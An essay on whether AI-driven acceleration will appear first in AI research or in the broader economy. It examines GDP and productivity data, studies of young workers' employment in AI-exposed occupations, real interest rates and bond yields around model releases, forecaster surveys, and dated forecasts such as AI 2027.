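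An investment boom can raise GDP before anyone uses the new equipment. If a company pays American builders $10 billion for a data centre, GDP rises by up to $10 billion that year, even if the building stands empty. If it spends the $10 billion on chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by that amount and cancel out, because GDP excludes imports. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that a surge in imports of chips and related goods held back third-quarter growth. He also says data centres squeezed out home building, which fell at an annual rate of 3.3 per cent.

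No official series separates growth caused by building data centres from growth caused by using AI, but company spending gives a rough limit on the growth from building. The five largest builders spent about $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and a paper summarised in Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* estimates they will spend $755 billion in 2026. The extra $375 billion equals 1.25 per cent of a $30 trillion economy. If half of it went on imports and foreign sites, the direct contribution to US growth would be about 0.6 percentage points.

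Construction adds to growth only while spending is rising. The same paper forecasts that the five companies will spend a record $1.09 trillion in 2027. The increase of $335 billion would be slightly smaller than the increase in 2026, so construction would contribute less to growth. If spending then stayed at $1.09 trillion, it would contribute nothing. By contrast, AI that helps people do more work per hour can keep raising output as more firms adopt it.

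Productivity is a better guide than GDP to how much firms gain from using AI, because building a data centre adds to hours worked as well as to output, and so should affect output per hour less than it affects GDP. In the third quarter, labour productivity in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent and was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019.

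An extra 0.7 points a year would matter a great deal if it lasted, but this period began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic. Firms also now have more equipment per worker, which raises output per hour even if they use it no more efficiently. As of July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab had found no break in the growth of total factor productivity, which excludes that effect.

Another way to separate the effects of building AI from those of using it, suggested by Nordhaus's sixth test, is to look at industries that buy AI but don't make it. If AI were already transforming ordinary work, productivity should be rising quickly in many of them. In manufacturing as a whole, it rose at an annual rate of only 0.3 per cent in the third quarter. One quarter in one sector is weak evidence, and current AI is more useful in offices than in factories, so productivity growth in insurance,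 law and accounting would be a better test.

### The overall labour market

American output grew in the third quarter with almost no increase in hours worked, a pattern widespread automation might produce. Employers have also nearly stopped adding jobs. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports a loss of 6,000 jobs in November and an average gain of 67,000 a month over the previous year.

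But the labour force also shrank by about a million over the year to November, and economists suggested retirement and tighter immigration as possible reasons. Unemployment was only 4.0 per cent, and layoffs in September were little changed. If AI were displacing large numbers of workers, unemployment should be higher, at least for a while.

Wages don't clearly point to an economy-first takeoff either. Such a takeoff should bring an early boom in pay for work AI cannot do. Average hourly earnings rose by 3 per cent over the year to November, while consumer prices rose by 3.8 per cent over the year to October. The average could hide a boom in a few occupations, so figures for electricians or nurses would be a better test.

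### The "Canaries" study

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They found that employment of young Americans had fallen in occupations exposed to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) extends their work using records from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers.

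The lab follows the same 25,000 firms over the five years to April 2026. Those firms employed 4.6 million people with a known occupation in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The lab ranks more than 730 occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI, divides them into five groups, and compares employment in each group by age.

| Yearly change in employment since November 2022 | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
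|---|---|---|
| Workers of all ages | +2.0 per cent | +1.1 per cent |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 | +2.0 per cent | −3.8 per cent |

Compounded to April 2026, these rates mean that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 18 per cent relative to the least exposed since ChatGPT came out. For workers of all ages, the relative fall is about 3 per cent. Young software developers and customer service workers lost many jobs, while the number of young home health aides grew. The pattern is similar but weaker among workers up to age 34.

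Young people's employment fell, or grew less, in occupations where users tend to delegate whole tasks to AI, but it showed no clear relationship with the share of use in which people and AI work together. This makes AI a more plausible cause of the weaker employment, because handing over whole tasks should replace more labour than getting help with them.

A fall of this size among young workers can easily go unnoticed in national figures. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of the sample, and workers in the most exposed occupations made up 38.3 per cent. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, about 2.8 per cent of all workers would be young and in the most exposed occupations. An 18 per cent shortfall among them would reduce total employment by half a per cent, or less if they found other jobs.

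The main objection is that remote work could be the real cause. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, and both AI and remote work spread quickly in the early 2020s. If firms find it harder to train beginners at a distance, they may prefer experienced staff. The Stanford researchers say their pattern remains after they control for remote work and interest rates, and after excluding the technology industry. But Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler (2026) found that exposure to remote work could explain the decline they observed in junior hiring.

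In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found similar differences between age groups, but the changes inside firms were unrelated to whether those firms encouraged staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, firms that promoted it should have changed more. In the United States, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger (2026) did find that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that didn't. Both results could be right, because encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much weaker form of adoption than reorganising work around AI.

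Studies of total employment mostly find no effect of AI. The Budget Lab at Yale, using the government's monthly household survey, found little relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its employment. A follow-up by Martha Gimbel, Joshua Kendall and Ryan Nunn, which allowed for earlier differences between occupations, reached the same conclusion. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, using data up to 2024, found that exposed sectors had gained jobs. These findings are consistent with the Stanford data, which also show only modest differences across all ages.

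The Stanford sample leaves out firms that opened or closed during the five years, so it would miss young people who moved to start-ups. It also doesn't represent the whole American labour market. On balance, job prospects have probably worsened for young people in exposed occupations, and AI is likely part of the cause, though this isn't proven.

Even if AI is entirely responsible, the finding does little to distinguish a research-first takeoff from an economy-first one. Early losses in programming are plausible in a research-first takeoff because programming is among the first skills to improve. They could also be the first of several waves in an economy-first takeoff, or one step in a gradual change that moves from occupation to occupation. The next few occupations affected should be more informative, especially if losses spread quickly to experienced workers outside software.

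### What firms do with AI

Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, they found that AI adoption is widespread and highest among American firms. Firms expect to use most kinds of AI more over the next three years, with relatively large increases for robotics and self-driving vehicles. They don't expect the same for text generation, perhaps because they already use it nearly everywhere they want to, or because they have found it less valuable than they hoped.

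Surveys of individual workers and consumers have generally found rising use too, although some recent ones found that use at work fell. These surveys usually count who uses AI, not how much work it does. A firm can count as an adopter whether it has automated its customer service or just has one person who asks a chatbot for a slogan. Spending is a better measure of how heavily customers use AI, and Anthropic's existing customers have increased theirs about ninefold in a year.

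Heavy use of AI can still produce few finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity in software development far more than it increased releases. People still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to use it. Software is the industry where AI has advanced furthest, so if output lags behind activity there, it will probably lag in other industries too.

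### Three explanations for small effects

Aggregate effects could be small because AI is improving research before it improves the economy, because firms are slow to adopt it, or because statisticians are failing to measure its benefits. They could also be small early in an economy-first takeoff, when AI is still too small a part of the economy to noticeably change the total.

A research-first takeoff would leave output growth near normal until late, so national data can't yet provide much evidence for or against it. The laboratories are a better place to test it, because research there should keep accelerating even while productivity in most other industries stays near its old trend.

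Slow diffusion has more historical precedent. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. After a capable model is invented, companies still have to build reliable products, and customers have to change their habits, contracts, training and management. Each step takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

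This could hide a valuable technology, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that AI would raise output by 10 per cent if every firm used it fully, and that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first and fastest halfway through. The table shows how much AI would then add to growth each year.

| Time for adoption to go from 10 to 90 per cent | Added growth when adoption is 10 per cent | Added growth when adoption is 50 per cent |
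|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 years | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 20 years | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 40 years | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |

If adoption takes 20 years, AI adds only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in the early stages, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Even the fastest stage would look like a decade of strong growth rather than an explosion. The eventual gain is the same in every row.

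Nordhaus wrote that an early reader had made a version of this argument, pointing out that businesses took years or decades to learn to use steam and electricity. He replied that those technologies made human workers more productive, whereas sufficiently advanced AI would replace them. Cutting an aircraft's pilots from two to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting them from one to none means the supply of pilots no longer limits output. His reply holds for AI that can do a whole job alone, but most current systems still leave some of the work to people, so the comparison with electricity is more reasonable for now.

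Rapid growth in AI sales is compatible with slow diffusion if a few firms are adopting AI very quickly and the rest are not. In that case, the leading firms should pull ahead of their competitors, which should slowly copy them. If most firms caught up within two or three years, the comparison with electricity's slow spread would be wrong.

### What the statistics may be missing

The best-developed argument about mismeasurement is the productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson has championed. To benefit from a new technology, firms have to retrain staff and reorganise work. This is investment, but national accounts record most of it as an ordinary cost. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are reorganising and too high once the reorganisation starts to raise output.

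Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of output a year. The firm moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI, so its measured output falls to $9.5 million and its measured productivity falls by 5 per cent. If the redesign is worth $500,000, the firm's true output is still $10 million. The next year, all 100 employees do their normal work and produce $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 16 per cent, although the true improvement is 10 per cent.

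Brynjolfsson thinks AI has begun to raise US productivity. In Fortune (2026), he estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade, and said the country was entering a "harvest phase". Imas had thought that the gains found in studies of individual workers were not yet visible in national data, but in spring 2026 a large upward revision to those data persuaded him that the gains were beginning to appear (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, 2026).

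The evidence since then is mixed. Productivity growth of 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026 is above the old average, but lower than Brynjolfsson's figure for 2025 and about the same as the average since 2019. The Stanford lab he directs still graded productivity growth as neutral in July. The J-curve can explain both weak and strong productivity, so it is hard to disprove unless someone says when the low point will end. Brynjolfsson has said when, so several more years of growth near 1.5 per cent would be strong evidence against his view.

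GDP excludes the benefits that consumers get from free chatbots. These benefits could be large without showing that a takeoff is under way. They are also a poor explanation for missing gains in business. Nordhaus noted that if an office buys better software and statisticians fail to record the improvement, the office should still produce more from its recorded inputs, so the gain would appear as higher productivity in the industry that uses the software.

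Measuring prices is another source of error. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the upward revision to third-quarter investment, mainly because the government had revised its estimates of software prices. To calculate real growth, statisticians remove price changes from spending. A 10 per cent rise in software spending counts as about 7 per cent more software if prices rose by 3 per cent, and about 13 per cent more if they fell by 3 per cent. When a program's quality changes quickly, nobody can be sure which price change is right.

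The explanations make different predictions for the next few years.

| Explanation | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Research-first takeoff | Research keeps accelerating; productivity elsewhere changes little, then jumps late | Broad productivity gains arrive before capabilities surge |
| Slow diffusion | Gains of a few tenths of a point a year, spreading from leading firms to others | Productivity growth rises by several points within two or three years |
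| Productivity J-curve | Several years of unusually strong measured productivity, first where firms reorganised early | Firms that reorganised early do no better than the rest |
| Unpriced benefits | Growing use of free AI and little change in GDP | People say they would give up free AI for a small payment |

More than one of these can be true. A laboratory could be speeding up its own research while other firms are slow to adopt AI and statisticians undercount the early benefits. Productivity growth in the next two years will be more useful for testing the J-curve than for distinguishing research-first takeoff from slow diffusion.

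### Publication delays and revisions

Official statistics describe the recent past, and first estimates can be badly wrong. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on 29 October, put third-quarter growth at 3.4 per cent. On 25 November the bureau raised the figure to 4.3 per cent, and it planned a third estimate for 23 December. The revision of 0.9 percentage points is larger than AI's contribution to growth at any stage of the 20-year adoption curve.

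Other figures have been revised even more. The first count of American job gains in 2025 was 584,000, later revised to 181,000. Fewer workers for the same output means higher productivity, and Fortune reported signs of a productivity surge partly because fourth-quarter output was on course to grow by 3.7 per cent. The latest official figure for that quarter is 0.2 per cent. The difference lowers growth over the four quarters of 2025 by about 0.9 points, so an observer who relied on the early output estimate would have seen a much stronger signal than the later figure supports.

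The government will probably revise its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth as well. It published the first estimate, 3.6 per cent, on 5 November, before it raised its estimate of output. It has already revised second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent.

Because of these delays, a short takeoff would not show up in GDP data until it was over. Suppose output responds to better AI immediately, and a cautious observer waits for two full quarters of abnormal growth. If the surge begins on the first day of a quarter, the observer waits six months for the two quarters to end and about one more for the first estimate. If it begins just after a quarter has started, the wait is nearly ten months. A takeoff shorter than seven months would therefore end before the evidence arrived. A very large jump might be obvious after one quarter, but that would still take at least four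 months.

Output is unlikely to respond immediately, since firms need time to adopt new systems. If adoption took six months, the wait before GDP figures showed the effect would grow to between 13 and 16 months. People who expect better algorithms to drive the takeoff tend to imagine it lasting 3 to 12 months, so it could end before the figures showed it had begun. An economy-first takeoff lasting several years would leave much more time for the effect to appear in the figures, even allowing for revisions to them.

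The Stanford tracker would react more slowly to a moderate surge because it uses one-year averages. If growth rose from 2.5 to 6 per cent, the average would be 3.4 per cent after one quarter, 4.3 per cent after two, and 6 per cent only after a full year. Payroll data arrive sooner. The government planned to publish its December jobs figures on 8 January, and ADP's records can show changes in a single occupation. But these data would give early warning only if employers changed staffing as fast as AI improved.

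## Market prices and forecasts

A short takeoff could be over before it appeared in GDP, but investors reprice bonds and shares within minutes of news. Those prices depend on investors' expectations for the coming decades, so they should move before output does if investors see a takeoff coming. Researchers can also survey forecasters, with the advantage that they can ask directly what would happen first.

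### Why expected growth raises interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates are a good place to look for expectations of transformative AI. A real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and some will want to borrow, so borrowers have to offer savers a higher return. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so fear of catastrophe should raise rates too. In Malawi, people saved more when a new AIDS treatment allowed them to live longer, which is some evidence that saving responds to life expectancy.

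The simplest version of the argument is a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* is how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time, so 1/*σ* measures their aversion to uneven consumption. Chow and colleagues use benchmark values of 1 per cent for *ρ* and 1 for *σ*. With these values, if expected growth is 2 per cent a year, the real rate is 1 + 2 = 3 per cent. If expected growth rises to 10 per cent, the real rate rises to 11 per cent.

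A change that large would be hard to miss. A bond that pays an inflation-adjusted $100 in ten years is worth $74 today at a real interest rate of 3 per cent and $35 at 11 per cent. An investor who foresaw the boom before everyone else could sell at $74 and buy back at $35, and such sales would push up rates long before the boom arrived.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Economists usually set *σ* between 0.2 and 2, so the same eight-point rise in expected growth could raise rates by anything from 4 to 40 points. In data from up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that each extra point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.53 points higher on average, which would make the rise about 4 points. But expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the variation in rate changes. The researchers also excluded changes in growth forecasts of more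 than half a point between surveys, so applying their estimate to an eight-point jump is a big extrapolation.

### What a minority view does to prices

The example also assumes that everyone is sure of the boom. Suppose instead that investors see a chance *p* that, before a bond matures, AI either kills everyone or makes people so rich that more money is no use to them. In those cases the repayment is worthless, so the bond's price falls by the fraction *p*. For a bond with *n* years left, the yearly yield rises by

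−ln(1 − *p*)/*n*

| Chance of an extreme outcome before the bond matures | Added yield, 10-year bond | Added yield, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25 per cent | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50 per cent | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

If investors gave AI a 10 per cent chance of ending the world, or of ending scarcity, within 30 years, the 30-year interest rate would rise by less than half a percentage point. Ordinary rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't confidently expect a takeoff soon, but they do little to show that investors have dismissed the idea. The formula also treats extinction and the end of scarcity identically. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) concludes that asset prices can't be used to distinguish between the two.

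When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online post in 2023, 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They offered two explanations, that advanced AI was decades away or that markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The test is weakest for a research-first takeoff, because an observer who believes that the important evidence is inside a few laboratories, where most bond traders never see it, can reasonably choose the second explanation.

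Interest rates might also not rise even if investors expect growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that AI might keep inventing new goods worth buying. Extra money would then stay valuable however rich people became, and they would still want to save. People who think AI might make them either rich or unemployed also have a reason to save, in case they lose their jobs.

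Central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower real interest rates. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expects it to raise the neutral real rate, the level that prevails once temporary shocks have passed, because firms will want to invest and households will save less. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will lower costs and inflation, which implies that the Fed can keep real rates lower for some time without overheating the economy.

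### Rates are high, but probably not because of AI

Real rates have risen a lot. The usual measure is the yield on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. Real Investment Advice (2026) reports that the 30-year TIPS yield reached 3.05 per cent in mid-July 2026, the highest since the government reintroduced the bond in 2010. The 10-year yield was 2.50 per cent at an auction on 30 July, the highest auction yield in nearly 18 years. Axios' *What the rise in "real yields" says about markets* (2026) also describes long-term real yields as far above their usual level of recent decades.

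These rates are still far below takeoff levels. With the benchmark values for impatience and *σ*, a real rate of 3.05 per cent corresponds to consumption growth of about 2 per cent a year, which is unremarkable.

Rates can also rise for many other reasons. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to big jumps in TIPS yields after the US tariff announcements of April 2025 and after the start of the US-Iran war. Econbrowser's *Whither Real Rates?* attributes rising rates to government borrowing, slowing growth and a loss of confidence in policy. A Reuters columnist argues instead that bond markets may finally be responding to the latest AI spending plans. The column cites Barclays and the Institute of International Finance, which both expect AI investment to raise the neutral rate. This is the economy-first mechanism, since it works through demand for capital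 and doesn't require anyone to foresee a surge in capabilities.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tried to separate these causes. They used four models that estimate the neutral rate daily from bond prices, all of which show a rise of about one percentage point from their lows in 2020 or 2021. Over the three-day windows around 26 AI model releases, each estimate fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 points, whereas it should have risen if AI news had been pushing rates up. Changes around 52 pieces of news about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and changes around Federal Reserve meetings accounted for none of it.

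Most of the increase is therefore unexplained, and Christensen and Rudebusch call it a puzzle. Some of the increase came before ChatGPT, so AI is unlikely to have caused that part. Their data end in September 2025, so they can't show what drove yields to their peak in 2026. They also count only model releases as AI news. A cloud company's announcement that it will double its spending on data centres, the kind of news the Reuters column is about, would fall outside the windows.

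### Yields fall when models come out

Andrews and Farboodi found the same pattern with a different method in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), a revision of their earlier paper. They compared changes in yields around 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 with changes around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates. Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

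They also split the releases according to whether forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases that brought the date forward. The changes around the other 13 were smaller and could easily be due to chance. This pattern is hard to dismiss as a coincidence of timing, but there are so few releases that removing two or three can make the result statistically insignificant.

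Bond yields seem to fall in response to AI progress, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predict. In a simple model, the average fall around a release corresponds to a drop of about 0.05 percentage points in expected annual consumption growth, or of about 0.1 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Yields could also fall for reasons other than gloom about growth, which would be a strange response to good news about AI. AI may shift wealth towards rich households that save a lot of it, which would increase demand for safe bonds. It may also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download, which might fit the idea that it matters who gets the gains.

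These explanations concern who will get richer, by how much, and how certain people can be of it. None of them depends on whether research or the wider economy speeds up first.

### Share prices

Share prices are even harder to interpret, and Chow and colleagues give several reasons. Shares would be worthless if AI killed everyone, so hope about AI raises their prices while fear lowers them. Governments might seize the profits, or companies might give them away. The companies that matter may not be on the stock market, although Anthropic's share sale has made this less of a problem.

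Faster growth can also lower share prices by raising interest rates. Suppose investors expect both profits and consumption to grow 8 points faster. Under the Ramsey rule, the rate at which they discount future profits rises by 4 points if *σ* is 2, so shares rise. If *σ* is 0.5, the rate rises by 16 points and shares fall. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern around model releases in either the S&P 500 index or the share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips that several leading AI companies use.

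Comparing companies' share prices would do little to help an observer tell the two orderings apart. In an economy-first takeoff, profits should rise early at insurers, law firms and retailers that use AI well, while in a research-first takeoff, AI developers and chip makers should gain first. But investors who foresaw a research-first takeoff would also foresee the later gains at companies that use AI, and would buy the insurers' shares immediately. If these wider benefits arrived two years later than in an economy-first takeoff, and investors discounted profits at 5 per cent a year, the benefits would be worth only about 9 per cent less today, a difference too small to detect among the other things that move share prices.

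Bond yields at different maturities could show roughly when investors expected consumption to rise, but not what would cause it. For now, prices can at most show whether investors expect some large effect, and the evidence on that is mixed. Andrews and Farboodi cite Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, who argue that technology companies' enormous spending on AI, together with industry forecasts, implies that the companies expect high GDP growth, with a great deal of uncertainty. Bond investors seem less optimistic than these companies.

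### A small survey about acceleration

Forecasts avoid some of these problems because the question can specify the mechanism. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. It had only 18 participants: eight experts in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events of all kinds.

The main question was about effective compute, the combined measure of computing power and algorithms that Davidson's model also uses. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute rises fourfold. Participants gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it grew tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold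 a year over the two.

The experts' median answer was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. A company could meet the definition just by buying chips, which would be a sign of the investment loop. But both groups thought physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much. They expected improvements made after a model's initial training to be the most likely to speed up, so their answers are mostly about research.

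METR then asked how the answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5 per cent. The superforecasters' increase implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, so for them this would be useful but far from decisive evidence. Neither group thought it would mean much if AI beat people on day-long research tasks, since many participants already expected that by 2027.

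The two groups disagreed far more about what would happen outside the laboratories. The survey asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even when both groups were asked to assume that AI progress would accelerate threefold or tenfold. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI could do whatever people can. The superforecasters doubted this, and thought that physical limits and human intervention would get in the way. Their view is close to a research surge followed by slow diffusion, in which case national statistics would change little for a long time.

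These medians are uncertain because so few people answered, and METR warns that some answers to the same question differed by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts also date from August 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024, so a threefold acceleration would mean about 24 points a year. The best public scores have been rising by 14 to 16 points a year. If Anthropic's internal scores were rising at about that pace until October 2025, METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up would bring their rise to about 28 points a year. That pace would have to last for two years to count, and the survey's definition relies on experts' judgement of what models are worth, not on this index. Even so, the 8 per cent forecast now looks too low.

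### Forecasts with dates

The best-known research-first forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Epoch AI summarises the worldview behind it as one in which automating AI R&D leads to a surge in capabilities, which then creates a range of risks to humanity. The scenario's first big milestone is a "superhuman coder". AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* predicted when this would arrive partly by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. It also required the AI to finish each task at least as quickly and cheaply as a person.

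By December 2025 the forecasters' median date for full automation of coding was roughly three to five years later than before. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), this was mainly because they had improved their model of how AI speeds up research, and less because of new evidence about AI. The revision therefore mostly shows how much the date depends on the model, and is weak evidence about whether events in 2025 favoured a research-first takeoff.

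A simpler model, which Thomas Kwa described for METR in February 2026, has eight parameters and predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI R&D in about 2032. *METR Time Horizons* gives an earlier and more detailed sequence. If progress continued at its recent pace through 2027, models in early 2028 would manage tasks that take a person about six months. It estimates that this would probably make companies' internal research about twice as fast. AI capabilities would then start to improve more quickly, and AI would reach and surpass broadly human level in 2028 or 2029.

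Part of this sequence may be happening earlier than forecast. METR's October assessment found that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's estimate of AI's share of that speedup implies that AI had already made research about 1.7 times as fast. Yet the longest time horizon METR had measured was at least 16 hours, far short of the six-month tasks (about 1,000 working hours) in the forecast. If Tadepalli is right that other causes account for most of the speedup, AI contributed less and the forecast may still prove accurate.

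Economy-first predictions are harder to check against events so far. Jones and Tonetti's simulated growth paths run to 2060 and beyond, so a few quarters of data can't test them. AI revenue is a more useful test over the next few years. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales tripled each year, they would be a little under 2 per cent of GDP in early 2028, when *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that research will double in speed. They would reach 10 per cent in the late summer of 2029, around the time it forecasts that AI will pass human level.

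On those dates research would accelerate first, but the economic effects would follow so closely that the two might be hard to separate. If research is not automated until 2032, sales would pass 10 per cent of GDP by the spring of 2031 even if they only doubled each year. The same software loop could then start in an economy that AI had already transformed. The order could therefore reverse if automating research took a few years longer, a delay no larger than the one Kokotajlo's group made to its own forecast.
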